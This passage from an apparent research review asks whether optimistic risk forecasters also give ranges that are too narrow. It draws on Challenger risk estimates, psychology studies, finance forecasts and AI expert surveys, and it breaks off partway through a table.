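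Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known dangers would have given. Management's figure was a thousand times lower than the engineers', so unknown dangers can't explain most of the gap. One NASA document argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more such calculations until after Challenger.

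The case is strong evidence of optimism but provides little evidence of overprecision, because Feynman reports only single figures, without ranges. The gap between the managers' and engineers' figures shows that the two groups disagreed, not how uncertain either group was about its own estimate.

### When the two errors come apart

Leaving out a path to a good outcome makes a risk estimate too pessimistic, but its range is still too narrow. Suppose a forecaster expects harm of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and overlooks a 20% chance that a safeguard will prevent all of it. Including that chance lowers the mean to 80 and raises the standard deviation to about 40. If people overlooked good and bad paths equally often, and these mattered equally, their ranges would be too narrow but their estimates would not be optimistic overall. For omissions to cause both problems, people must overlook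 bad paths more often than good ones, or overlook bad paths that matter more. This may depend on who is forecasting, since Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish tasks.

Leaving out a branch can slightly raise the standard deviation if the branch has little spread and is close to the ordinary mean. If the disaster example had a 5% branch with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 in place of the disaster, leaving it out would lower the mean from 10.1 to 10 but raise the standard deviation from 4.9 to 5. The standard deviation falls sharply only when the missing branch is far from the rest or very uncertain itself, as catastrophes usually are.

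Forecasters who allow for unknown dangers can also overshoot. If the true chance of the disaster is 0.5% and a cautious forecaster assumes 5%, the mean will be 59.5 instead of 15 and the standard deviation will be 217 instead of 70, so the estimate is too high and the range too wide. In a survey that included both such forecasters and those who forgot the disaster, low estimates would go with narrow ranges, even if the errors cancelled out on average.

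It is hard to choose an allowance for unknown dangers because the right one has varied widely between rockets. Benjamin and colleagues compared each vehicle's total risk on its early flights with the risk from known dangers. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which engineers had built by replacing the unreliable parts of an older rocket, the two were about equal. Multiplying the known risk by five, the factor for the Shuttle before Challenger, would have given about five times Delta's total risk and half of Soyuz's.

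The right allowance also shrinks as a vehicle gains flight experience. Total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk models typically describe a mature vehicle, so new vehicles fail more often than predicted.

A fixed multiplier can correct the mean and still leave the range too narrow. Suppose the known risk is 1%, and the right multiplier is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 10. The mean risk is then 4.75%, and uncertainty about the multiplier alone gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Multiplying by five gives 5%, which is close to the right mean but includes none of this spread. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophic losses to estimate a multiplier from, and their multiplier would also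 have to cover the chance that the whole argument for safety is wrong.

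## How feelings, motives and doubt can link expected harm to perceived uncertainty

A forecaster who has listed every way an AI system could fail must still decide how likely each failure is. Feelings, hopes and doubts can sway that judgement, and they might cause linked errors in the estimate and its uncertainty range. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other hazards and of investments.

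These studies use "risk" in two ways. Psychologists usually ask people how risky something is, which gives a rating of danger, while in finance risk usually means variance. Suppose someone expects 20 units of harm from a technology, with a standard deviation of 4, and then hears something that makes them like it more. If they subtract 10 units from every outcome they had thought possible, the mean falls to 10 and the standard deviation stays at 4. If they halve every outcome instead, the mean also falls to 10, but the standard deviation falls to 2. The technology seems less dangerous in both cases, so a danger rating can't show whether the range of outcomes they thought possible became narrower.

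### Judging danger by liking

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something's risks and benefits by one's overall feeling about it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue that the feeling comes first and both judgements follow from it. If so, telling people that a technology is useful should also make it seem safer.

They tested this on more than 200 American students, who rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each technology, and rated them again. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text wasn't about benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and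 technology, the changes in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75. The two exceptions were that playing down the benefits of nuclear power and of food preservatives did not make them seem riskier.

Many students did not respond as predicted. In the 331 cases where a text shifted its target rating in the intended direction, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. The overall pattern still seems real, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits.

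Finucane and colleagues point out that societies tend to ban dangerous things that have little benefit, so among permitted technologies the more useful ones should be, if anything, more dangerous. A careful reasoner who learned that nuclear power was very useful would therefore have no obvious reason to think it safer, which suggests that the students were consulting their feelings. But they might have been reasoning if they took "risky" to mean "risky on balance" and subtracted the benefits before answering.

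Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by hurrying people, since weighing up risks and benefits takes longer than consulting a feeling. They asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation across students between risk and benefit ratings was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. Time pressure strengthened the link for 19 of the 23 items. The average correlation within each student's ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, but this difference was only borderline significant. Finucane and colleagues accept that neither experiment excludes reasoning altogether.

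These experiments are fairly good evidence that liking a technology makes people see less danger in it, so someone excited about AI's benefits may underestimate its harms. But nobody in the experiments gave a range, so they don't show that liking also causes overprecision.

Forecasts of share prices come closer to doing so. In *Low Risk and High Return*, Kempf, Merkle and Niessen-Ruenzi (2014) asked people how much they liked well-known companies and had them forecast the shares' risk and return. People predicted high returns and low risk for companies they liked, and the reverse for companies they disliked. This is the opposite of the pattern in standard finance theory, where investors demand higher returns for holding riskier shares.

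Kempf and colleagues found that the pattern was weaker among people who understood finance better and stronger among people who were more confident in their ratings. The first result suggests that the pattern didn't arise because people liked companies they knew to be steadily profitable, since one would then expect it to be stronger among people who understood finance better.

Even here, an investor who forecasts low risk may not expect a narrow range of returns, because many people think of risk as the chance of losing money. If a share's return follows a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the chance of a loss is 40%. Raising the mean to 10% with the same spread lowers that chance to 31%. An investor who is optimistic only about the mean return could therefore also report less risk.

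Mood would provide a cleaner test than liking, because the weather or a favourite team's defeat can change how investors feel without changing what they know about a company. Researchers could survey the same investors several times a year and ask for both a central forecast of returns and a range. If investors forecast higher returns and gave narrower ranges on sunny days, mood would be a much better explanation for both changes than knowledge.

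### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

People may also expect good outcomes because they enjoy doing so. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker model people whose hopeful beliefs make them happier now but lead them to make worse decisions. The "optimal" beliefs are those that maximize a person's average well-being over a lifetime, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and what really happens. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people balance the two unconsciously, so they don't notice their bias.

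In this model, a little optimism nearly always leaves people better off. Suppose that each percentage point by which someone underestimates the chance of an accident gives them 2 units of comfort. They also take too few precautions, which does them harm equal, in the same units, to the square of the error in points. An error of half a point gives 1 unit of comfort and does only 0.25 units of harm, because slightly relaxing sensible precautions does little damage. The best error is 1 point, which gives 2 units of comfort and does 1 unit of harm. At 2 points, the harm cancels out the comfort. If errors did four times as much harm, the best error would be a quarter of a point.

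The model therefore predicts that people will be optimistic, but less so when their mistakes have worse consequences. This fits the finding in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* that paying people for accurate predictions reduced their bias. Brunnermeier and Parker also allow people in their model to believe that a possible event is impossible, so hope might be one reason forecasters leave out failure paths.

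For variance, the prediction depends on how people feel about uncertainty and what decision they face. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a person with an uncertain income decides how much to save. The satisfaction from spending an amount c is ac − (b/2)c², where a and b are positive constants. If the person expects to spend m on average, with variance v, their expected satisfaction is

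am − (b/2)(m² + v).

Uncertainty therefore makes the future less pleasant to think about, by (b/2)v. With this formula, the person's saving depends only on the income they expect on average, so false certainty doesn't make their decisions worse. The optimal belief has a variance of zero and a mean that is too high, making the person both optimistic and overprecise.

But this result depends on the formula. In more realistic versions, people save extra when they are unsure about the future. Overestimating how much their income varies would then offset some of the overspending that optimism causes, and Brunnermeier and Parker say the optimal beliefs may overstate both the mean and the variance.

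According to *Optimal illusions and decisions under risk* (2005), which analyses an investor's choice between a safe and a risky asset, the optimal beliefs allow only two possible returns. Brunnermeier and Parker describe such beliefs as focusing on the best and worst outcomes. Putting all the probability on the two ends of a scale gives the largest possible variance for a given mean. The same motive can therefore produce complete certainty in one decision and the greatest possible spread in another.

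Hope can also make people disagree in a way that can look like a joint bias. In an example from Brunnermeier and Parker, an asset pays 1.2 with a probability of 75% and 0.4 with a probability of 25%. At its market price of 0.986, 78% of investors put the chance of the good payoff at 82% and buy the asset. The other 22% put it at 38% and bet against the asset. Their beliefs imply the following returns.

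| | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who buy | 7% | 31 points |
| Investors who bet against the asset | −29% | 39 points |
| True values | 1.4% | 35 points |

A survey of these investors would find that those who expected higher returns also saw less variance. But they are all hopeful about their own bets, and the variance differs because a probability of 82% is further from one half than 38% is. If people who estimate AI risk behave the same way, those who have staked money or a reputation on AI going well will expect too little harm, and those who have staked either on AI going badly will expect too much.

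It is less clear that people believe what they want to. Sports fans expect their own team to win, but fans of strong teams have good reason to. Bar-Hillel and Budescu looked for wishful thinking in the experiments reported in their 1995 paper, *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, and mostly failed to find it. In a 2007 review of such experiments, Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the result they want in simple games of chance, such as guessing whether the next card will be a marked one, but found little evidence that wanting a result raises the probability people give it. A person who has to guess between two equally likely cards may as well name the one they hope for, even if they don't think it more likely. This distinction matters because risk estimates are usually probabilities.

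Evidence on how people revise their beliefs is also weak. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel found that people changed their minds more after good news about the climate than after bad news. The effect was small and did not appear in a second, smaller study. Motivated belief remains a plausible cause of low AI risk estimates, especially among people with a lot to gain from AI. It is a poor explanation for narrow ranges, because the theory gives no consistent prediction about them.

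### When certainty suggests greater harm

People may also expect more harm when certainty is greater. Løhre (2018), in *Stronger, sooner, and more certain climate change*, found a link between certainty and the strength of outcomes in revised climate forecasts, so someone who hears that scientists have become more certain about global warming may also expect it to be greater or to come sooner. If people thought about AI risk in the same way, those who gave narrow ranges would also give high estimates of harm, and overprecision would make people too worried.

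The inference is sometimes reasonable. Suppose scientists' forecast of warming is a bell curve with a mean of 2°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C, so the chance of at least 2°C is 50%. If they raise the mean to 2.5°C, the chance becomes 84%. Anyone who hears only that 2°C of warming is now more likely would be right to expect more warming. If the scientists then halve the standard deviation and leave the mean at 2.5°C, the chance rises to 98%, but the expected warming stays the same. "More certain" can describe either revision, but only the second narrows the range of likely temperatures.

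People also seem to read too much into revisions. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) describes a "trend effect", in which people who learn that an event has become more certain expect it to become more certain still in later forecasts. The effect persisted when people considered the reasons for the forecast. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable like this, because anyone who expects to raise a probability next year already has reason to raise it now.

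Changing how a forecast expresses certainty may have no effect. An earlier experiment by Ballard and Lewandowsky compared two descriptions of the same climate projection. One gave a range of temperatures for a fixed year (a rise of between 1.6°C and 2.4°C by 2065), and the other gave a definite temperature and a range of years (a rise of at least 2°C at some point between 2054 and 2083). The second version made people more certain and more concerned. But two new studies by a team that included both researchers found no difference between the versions (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019, *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?*). These studies changed the wording of a single forecast, so they don't contradict Løhre's finding about revised forecasts. But they make it doubtful that a developer could change how much harm people expect from an AI system just by moving the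 uncertainty from one part of the forecast to another.

### Doubt about one's own reasoning

People who aren't sure how to work out a probability tend to give an answer nearer the middle of the scale. For a rare harm, this means that doubt raises the estimate. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied this in experiments with more than 3,000 people. Some of the tasks had a correct answer that participants could calculate with Bayes' theorem. For example, suppose a computer picks bag A 10% of the time and bag B otherwise, and that 70% of the balls in bag A are red, compared with 30% in bag B. If it draws a red ball, the chance that it picked bag A is

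(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%.

After giving their answers, participants said how sure they were that the correct answer was within a two-point window around their own. Enke and Graeber call a lack of this confidence "cognitive uncertainty". Participants reported some cognitive uncertainty in more than 90% of these tasks, and the more they reported, the closer their answers were to 50%.

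Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which a person combines the result of their own unreliable reasoning with a default answer. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe people who have trouble with Bayes' theorem as putting more weight on this default. Suppose the default is 50% and counts for as much as two observations, and the correct probability of some harm is 1%. If Ana's reasoning is worth 98 observations, her average answer will be

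(98 × 1% + 2 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 2%.

If Ben's reasoning is worth only eight observations, his average answer will be

(8 × 1% + 2 × 50%) ÷ 10 = 11%.

The standard deviations of their beliefs will be about 1 point for Ana and 9 points for Ben. Ana has both the lower estimate and the narrower range, but she isn't biased towards optimism, because both answers are too high and hers is closer to the truth. If the correct probability were 90%, the narrower range would go with the higher estimate, with average answers of 89% for Ana and 82% for Ben.

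Ana's confidence would be a problem if her reasoning had left out a failure path and the true chance of harm was 10%. Ben's 11% would then be nearly right, but only because his default happened to move his estimate in the right direction. This mechanism could therefore lead many assessors to give low estimates with narrow ranges, and one would have to check how good their reasoning was to know whether they were overprecise.

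Enke and Graeber tested whether difficulty was responsible by making the tasks harder, either writing some of the numbers as algebraic expressions or adding further stages of chance. Participants became less sure of their answers, which also moved closer to the middle. The experiments don't settle whether people move towards the middle because their reasoning is unreliable or because they know it is. This matters for attempts to correct low AI risk estimates by making people list what they don't know. The exercise could raise their estimates if awareness of doubt moves people, but might change only the range around them if the unreliable reasoning itself is responsible.

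In 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama that there was a 30% to 95% chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama replied that it was 50:50. In a column about their research, Enke and Graeber interpret his reply as a way of saying "I don't know". Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% may likewise mean that they have no idea.

Cognitive uncertainty also differs slightly from spread. Omar was unsure whether the redesigned agent had a flaw, but he could be sure that he had calculated his mean of 1% correctly. He would then have no cognitive uncertainty, despite a standard deviation of 3 points. Conversely, a person might know that an agent's failure rate is exactly 1% but struggle to work out the chance of five failures in 100 runs. In tasks like the one with the bags, participants had all the information they needed, so their doubts were only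 about their own reasoning. But Enke and Graeber also asked for forecasts of economic quantities such as inflation, where participants might not have known or remembered the relevant facts. People who estimate AI risk usually lack information too, so their doubts are probably about both the facts and their own reasoning.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing people's moods, incentives or doubts and asking for a central estimate and a range each time. Raising doubt would be particularly informative for rare harms, because people should then expect more harm if cognitive uncertainty is the cause, but less if they link certainty with strong outcomes.

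| Explanation | Better mood or more liking | More reward for accuracy | More doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | Expected harm falls; no firm prediction for spread | Little change, unless people think for longer | No firm prediction |
| Motivated belief | No direct prediction | Expected harm rises towards the accurate value; spread may rise or fall | No firm prediction |
| Link between certainty and strong outcomes | No prediction | No prediction | Expected harm falls as the forecast becomes less certain |
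| Cognitive uncertainty | No prediction | Little change, unless people reason better | Estimates of rare harms rise and estimates of likely harms fall; spread grows |

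## What forecasters' records show about optimism and narrow ranges

Investors and managers often give both a central estimate and a range, and they usually learn the outcome within a year or so. Researchers can therefore check whether overly optimistic forecasters also give ranges that are too narrow. In most studies of these forecasts, optimism means expecting share prices or profits to be higher than they turn out, which corresponds to expecting too little harm from AI.

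Researchers have often failed to separate optimism from overly narrow ranges. Moore and Healy wrote in 2008 that the most popular way of studying overconfidence mixed up overestimation and overprecision. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Optimism or Over-Precision?*, quote this criticism and argue that it also applies to research on chief executives. Economists usually classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept share options long after it made sense to cash them in. Keeping the options suggests optimism about the share price. But an option is worth more when the price is likely to move a lot, so a chief executive who underestimates how much it will move should be less keen to keep one. Some economists nevertheless treated keeping options too long as a sign of both errors.

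When few outcomes fall inside a forecaster's ranges, the cause could be optimism or ranges that are too narrow. Optimism produces misses mostly on one side, while narrow ranges produce misses on both. Suppose an optimistic forecaster gives 80% intervals of the right width, but their estimates are one standard deviation too high. About 60% of outcomes will fall inside the intervals, 39% below and 1% above. If the estimates are instead right on average but the intervals are half as wide as they should be, 48% of outcomes will fall inside and 26% on each side.

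### Finance chiefs and the stock market

For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2010), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They repeated the survey every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives also gave an 80% interval, with a one in ten chance that the return would be below the low figure and a one in ten chance that it would be above the high figure.

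Across 13,346 forecasts, the intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The return fell below the interval in 31% of cases and above it in 33%, as one would expect from overprecision.

The executives were also optimistic, by 3.1 percentage points on average, but this explains almost none of the misses. Their average expected return was 5.8%, and their average interval ran from −2.7% to 11.8%. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, the index's average volatility since 1950, that interval would contain about 40% of outcomes whether the true average was 2.7% or 5.8%. In the second case, the executives would not have been optimistic at all. The problem was that their intervals were too narrow, averaging 14.5 points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of yearly returns covered 42 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval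 that wide.

The intervals were also too narrow when the executives were pessimistic. From June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period for the market, returns averaged 2.8 points above the executives' forecasts. Their intervals contained 59% of the outcomes, and most of the other outcomes were now above the intervals.

The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because hundreds of executives were forecasting the same return each quarter and the yearly periods overlapped. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at about 8 percentage points, so the gap between 36% and 80% is still far too large to be chance. They also cite a Japanese survey with a hit rate of about 36%, but it covered roughly the same decade and therefore many of the same shocks.

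The executives' forecasts had no detectable relation to later returns, so an ability to predict the market does not justify their narrow intervals. Ben-David and colleagues tested whether poor arithmetic could explain them. In one survey, they asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year, without using a calculator. Just over half of the answers were within a year of the correct one, 20. The executives who were furthest off did not give narrower intervals, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, though even executives who were good at arithmetic could have misunderstood what an 80% interval is.

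### When the executives widened their ranges

Share returns over the previous 12 months had no detectable effect on the width of the executives' intervals or the return they expected.

The executives did respond to the VIX, an index of how much stock market movement option prices imply over the next 30 days. When the VIX was 9.4 points higher, a typical change, their intervals were 2.2 points wider and their expected returns about 0.7 points lower. Nearly all of the extra width came from a lower bottom figure, so they widened their ranges mainly to allow for worse outcomes, not better ones.

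This wasn't nearly enough. In the half of the surveys with the higher VIX, the intervals contained only 23% of outcomes, compared with 51% in the other half. The executives were also too optimistic by 5.2 points in the high-VIX half, compared with 0.8 in the other. The two errors grew together, but one unexpected crash would make everybody's forecasts look both too high and too narrow, so this doesn't show that the most optimistic executives were also the most overprecise.

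Changes in the VIX could also mislead a researcher who pooled all the surveys. High forecasts and narrow intervals are both more common in calm markets, so they would tend to occur together even if they were unrelated within each survey. Ben-David and colleagues avoided this by comparing each executive only with others who answered in the same quarter.

### Whether the optimists gave narrower ranges

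The executives also rated their optimism about their own company's finances from 0 to 100. More optimistic executives tended to give narrower intervals for the stock market, but the link was very weak. Intervals averaged 14.5 points wide, and executives who rated their optimism 20 points higher (about one standard deviation) gave intervals that were, on average, roughly 1 point narrower, or about 0.08 standard deviations. The link was even weaker for ten-year forecasts.

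The limits of a bounded scale can't explain this result, because the rating and the interval were about different things. A share index can also end up far above or below any likely forecast, so a high forecast leaves as much room for uncertainty as a low one. But a high rating may not be overoptimistic. Some of these companies presumably did have excellent prospects, and nobody checked the ratings against later results.

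In one survey, 331 executives also gave an expected return and an 80% interval for their own company's investment projects. Executives whose intervals for the stock market were one standard deviation narrower tended to give project intervals about 0.4 standard deviations narrower. Expecting a high return from the stock market did not predict narrow project intervals once Ben-David and colleagues had allowed for the width of the market intervals. Overprecision seems to carry over from one subject to another, largely independently of optimism.

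The project intervals implied an average standard deviation of only 5.3 points, compared with 36.5 points for public companies' returns on invested capital. The comparison is rough because a company's overall return also depends on much besides its new projects. Ben-David and colleagues couldn't score the project forecasts because they never saw the outcomes.

### Chief executives' earnings forecasts

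Companies often announce a range for the profit they expect to report at the end of the year. Huang and colleagues collected 18,375 of these ranges, issued by large American companies from 2001 to 2014, and attributed them to the chief executives. The actual profit fell outside the range 67% of the time. Companies don't say how likely the profit is to fall inside the range, but even a range meant to cover one standard deviation on either side should contain about two thirds of outcomes, and these contained one third.

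On average, the forecasts were slightly too low. Chief executives may prefer to promise too little and then beat the forecast, so the low forecasts may not reflect what they believed. Either way, the ranges were too narrow even though the central estimates were not optimistic.

To compare individuals, Huang and colleagues adjusted the forecasts for differences between companies, such as size and how much earnings usually varied, and for how early in the year the forecast came. They then averaged the results for each chief executive. Executives with narrower ranges missed more often, 71% of the time compared with 63% for the rest, so the narrow ranges didn't come from better forecasting.

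The correlation between optimism and narrowness was −0.12, so the more optimistic chief executives tended to give slightly wider ranges. Huang and colleagues see this as consistent with Moore and Healy's view that overprecision reduces overestimation. A simpler explanation may be that some companies' businesses became less stable in ways the adjustments missed. A sensible chief executive would then give a wider range, and if profits disappointed, the forecast would look optimistic in hindsight. Averaging over each chief executive's roughly 15 forecasts reduces this effect but may not remove it, because some companies struggle for years.

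The two errors also had different consequences. Companies whose chief executives gave narrow ranges invested about 1 percentage point more of their assets each year (the average was 9.4%) and spent most of the extra money buying other companies. Optimism made no detectable difference to investment. A single measure of overconfidence that combined the two errors would have hidden this difference.

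### A link in a sample of the German public

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues also found a weak link, but in the opposite direction to the one Huang and colleagues found. They measured overprecision by how much people's errors in dating historical events exceeded the errors they had expected to make. By this measure, 82% of people were overprecise. In the same survey, 578 participants forecast the DAX, the German share index, a year ahead.

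People whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher overestimated the DAX by 0.09 standard deviations more. The link is clear when tested on its own (p = 0.009) but marginal after correcting for the eight outcomes examined (p = 0.061).

Shared arithmetic can't explain the link, since the dates and the DAX have nothing to do with each other, but ignorance might. Someone who knows little history will make large errors, and will look overprecise unless they realise how large the errors are. Less educated people scored as more overprecise, and people who know less about many subjects may also have less realistic ideas about shares. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues adjusted for education and financial literacy, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

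### Expected returns and the fear of a crash

The evidence most often cited for a link comes from clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company. In *Five Facts About Beliefs and Portfolios* (2019), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues analysed 20,207 responses to ten surveys between February 2017 and August 2018. The clients stated the return they expected from American shares over the next year and assigned probabilities to five ranges of possible returns, the lowest of which was a fall of more than 30%.

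Investors who expected higher returns thought a crash was less likely. Those who put the probability of a crash 5 percentage points higher expected returns about 0.8 percentage points lower. The relationship was about half as strong when the same person's answers changed between surveys. The published version of the study, *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021), also reports the relationship both across investors and for the same investor over time.

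A higher mean lowers the chance of a loss or a crash even if the spread stays the same, so this doesn't by itself show that optimism goes with too little uncertainty. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, raising the mean from 5% to 10% cuts the chance of a fall of more than 30% from 4.0% to 2.3%.

The link between investors' crash probabilities and their expected returns is weaker than simple arithmetic implies. Suppose an investor moves 5 points of probability from a gain of 5% to a fall of at least 30% and changes nothing else. The outcomes are at least 35 points apart, so the expected return must fall by at least 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 points. The investors' expected returns fell by less than half as much. The link was stronger among those who put the chance of a crash between 0.1% and 10%, but their expected returns still fell by only about 1.3 points.

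Careless answers would weaken the link between investors' fear of a crash and the return they say they expect, and some investors who feared a crash may also have hoped for a boom. Another possible explanation is that many people do not report a mean when asked what they expect. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025), in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, cite the economist John Cochrane's warning that the everyday meaning of "expect" differs from the technical one. An investor who reports the most typical return can become much more worried about a crash without lowering that figure.

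Later surveys of Vanguard clients show the same pattern over time. The clients' average expected return fell to 1% during the crash of March 2020, and below zero after the American government announced new tariffs in April 2025. Their average estimate of the chance of a crash generally rises after the market falls. The investors were reacting to news, and reasonable people might well have revised both answers the same way.

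Professional investors may behave differently. Giglio and colleagues cite two studies in which professionals expected risky investments to beat safe ones by more when conditions were bad, and a third that found no pattern. A professional who follows standard finance theory and demands more reward for more risk could expect both a higher return and a wider range of outcomes.

### Stable narrowness and changeable optimism

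Optimism and overprecision don't always rise and fall together, which suggests that they don't have a single cause. Kinari (2016), in *Properties of expectation biases*, compared them in 14 sets of surveys in which people forecast Japan's Nikkei 225 share index a day, a week and a month ahead. On average, participants were pessimistic about the next day and optimistic about the next week and month, but they were overconfident at all three horizons. Optimism also varied considerably between samples taken at different times, while overconfidence stayed stable.

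Some of that variation in optimism probably came from the market. When an index falls unexpectedly, its forecasters look optimistic even if they haven't changed how they forecast. Kinari found that participants looked more optimistic when the Nikkei fell. This makes the contrast between changeable optimism and stable overconfidence weaker evidence that the two have separate causes.

Optimism and overconfidence also both increased with the forecast horizon. This might reflect a real link between the two, but the index moves further in a month than in a day, which allows larger errors of both kinds.

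Optimism looks more stable when people are compared at the same time, which removes the effect of the market. Giglio and colleagues found in 2019 that lasting differences between people accounted for 50–60% of the variation in Vanguard clients' beliefs. The finance executives' positions relative to their colleagues also persisted. Across responses at least a year apart, the correlation was 0.53 for the narrowness of their one-year intervals and 0.40 for their expected returns. Among chief executives, 74% of those with unusually narrow ranges in one year had them again the next, while 61% of those who were optimistic remained so. Both errors seem to be partly lasting traits, and overprecision is somewhat more persistent.

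### How strong the link is

| Study | Measure of centre | Measure of spread | Link found | Arithmetic ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues, stock market | Rating of own company's prospects | Width of 80% interval for the S&P 500 | Optimists' intervals very slightly narrower | Yes |
| Ben-David and colleagues, own projects | Expected return on the S&P 500 | Width of 80% interval for project returns | None, after allowing for the width of market intervals | Yes |
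| Huang and colleagues | Forecast earnings minus actual earnings | Width of announced range | Optimists' ranges slightly wider | Partly, by adjusting for differences between companies |
| Bosch-Rosa and colleagues | Forecast of the DAX minus actual level | Actual minus expected error about historical dates | Overprecise people slightly more optimistic | Yes |
| Kinari | Optimism about the Nikkei 225 | Overconfidence about the Nikkei 225 | Only optimism varied between samples; both rose with the horizon | Not for the rise with the horizon |
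| Giglio and colleagues | Expected return on American shares | Stated chance of a fall of more than 30% | Higher expected returns with a lower chance of a crash | No |

Forecasters in these records often give ranges that are too narrow, a bias called overprecision, whether they expect too much or too little. The link between overprecision and optimism is weak, and its direction depends on the setting. Where researchers measured the two on separate questions, the clearest links were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. If optimism and narrowness have a correlation of 0.09 and both follow bell curves, about 53% of the more optimistic half of forecasters will also be in the half with narrower ranges, compared with 50% if there were no link.

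Noisy measurements may make the link between optimism and narrow ranges look weaker than it is. The narrowness of an executive's interval in one survey correlated at only 0.53 with its narrowness in a later one. If the ratings of company prospects are about as noisy, the correlation between the underlying traits would be about 0.08 ÷ 0.53 = 0.15, which raises the 53% to 55%. Knowing only that a forecaster is optimistic therefore gives little reason to think their range is narrower than a pessimist's, though there is good reason to suspect that both ranges are too narrow.

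### From markets to rare harms

Forecasting a share index is in some ways easier than estimating AI risk. The finance executives had decades of past returns and could check their forecasts a year later, but they still didn't learn to give wide enough intervals. Ben-David and colleagues found that an executive who gave an interval implying less volatility than the VIX had a 98% chance of doing so again at the next comparison, at least a year later. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have far less history and almost no feedback, so their ranges are unlikely to be much better.

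The evidence about optimism applies less well to AI risk. We can learn little about how executives would judge a disaster that has never happened from whether they expect shares to return 4% or 8%. The crash question is the closest match, but the investors who answered it had a record to go on. Yearly falls of more than 30% occurred 3.7% of the time between 1927 and 2014, equivalent to about three years in 88. That is a small sample, but it is more than anyone has for AI catastrophes.

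The most important difference is the shape of the beliefs. An executive who gives too narrow a range for the stock market can still have the right mean, but for a small probability, too narrow a range around a sound median also makes the mean too low. The Vanguard answers suggest, but don't prove, that many people report something closer to a typical value than a mean. If people who estimate AI risk do the same, ordinary overprecision would be enough to make their estimates too low, even if optimistic people are no more overprecise than anyone else.

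## What AI expert surveys show

Most surveys about catastrophic AI risk collect one percentage from each expert, which doesn't show how wide the expert's own range is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception. In the autumn of 2023, about 2,700 AI researchers were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The forecasts are now dated, but the format is still the best for testing whether people who expect little harm also see little uncertainty.

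Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The optimists were 10 points less likely than the pessimists to give the opposite extreme at least a 5% chance, as one would expect if optimism and underestimated uncertainty went together. But the optimists may also have held stronger views. Someone who puts 97% on good outcomes can't give 5% to anything else, and the published percentages don't show how strong each group's views were.

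### Measuring the spread of a five-outcome answer

To measure each person's spread, a researcher could score the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. Suppose Nadia gives the five outcomes 60%, 30%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Her mean score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 − 0.015 × 1 − 0.005 × 2 = 1.475.

The average of her squared scores is 2.735, so her variance is 2.735 − 1.475² = 0.56. Because the scale is bounded, the largest possible variance for her mean is (2 − 1.475) × (1.475 + 2) = 1.82, and hers is 31% of that. The table compares her with two other imaginary researchers.

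| Researcher | Answer, from extremely good to extremely bad | Mean | Variance | Share of the largest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 60 / 30 / 8 / 1.5 / 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.56 | 31% |
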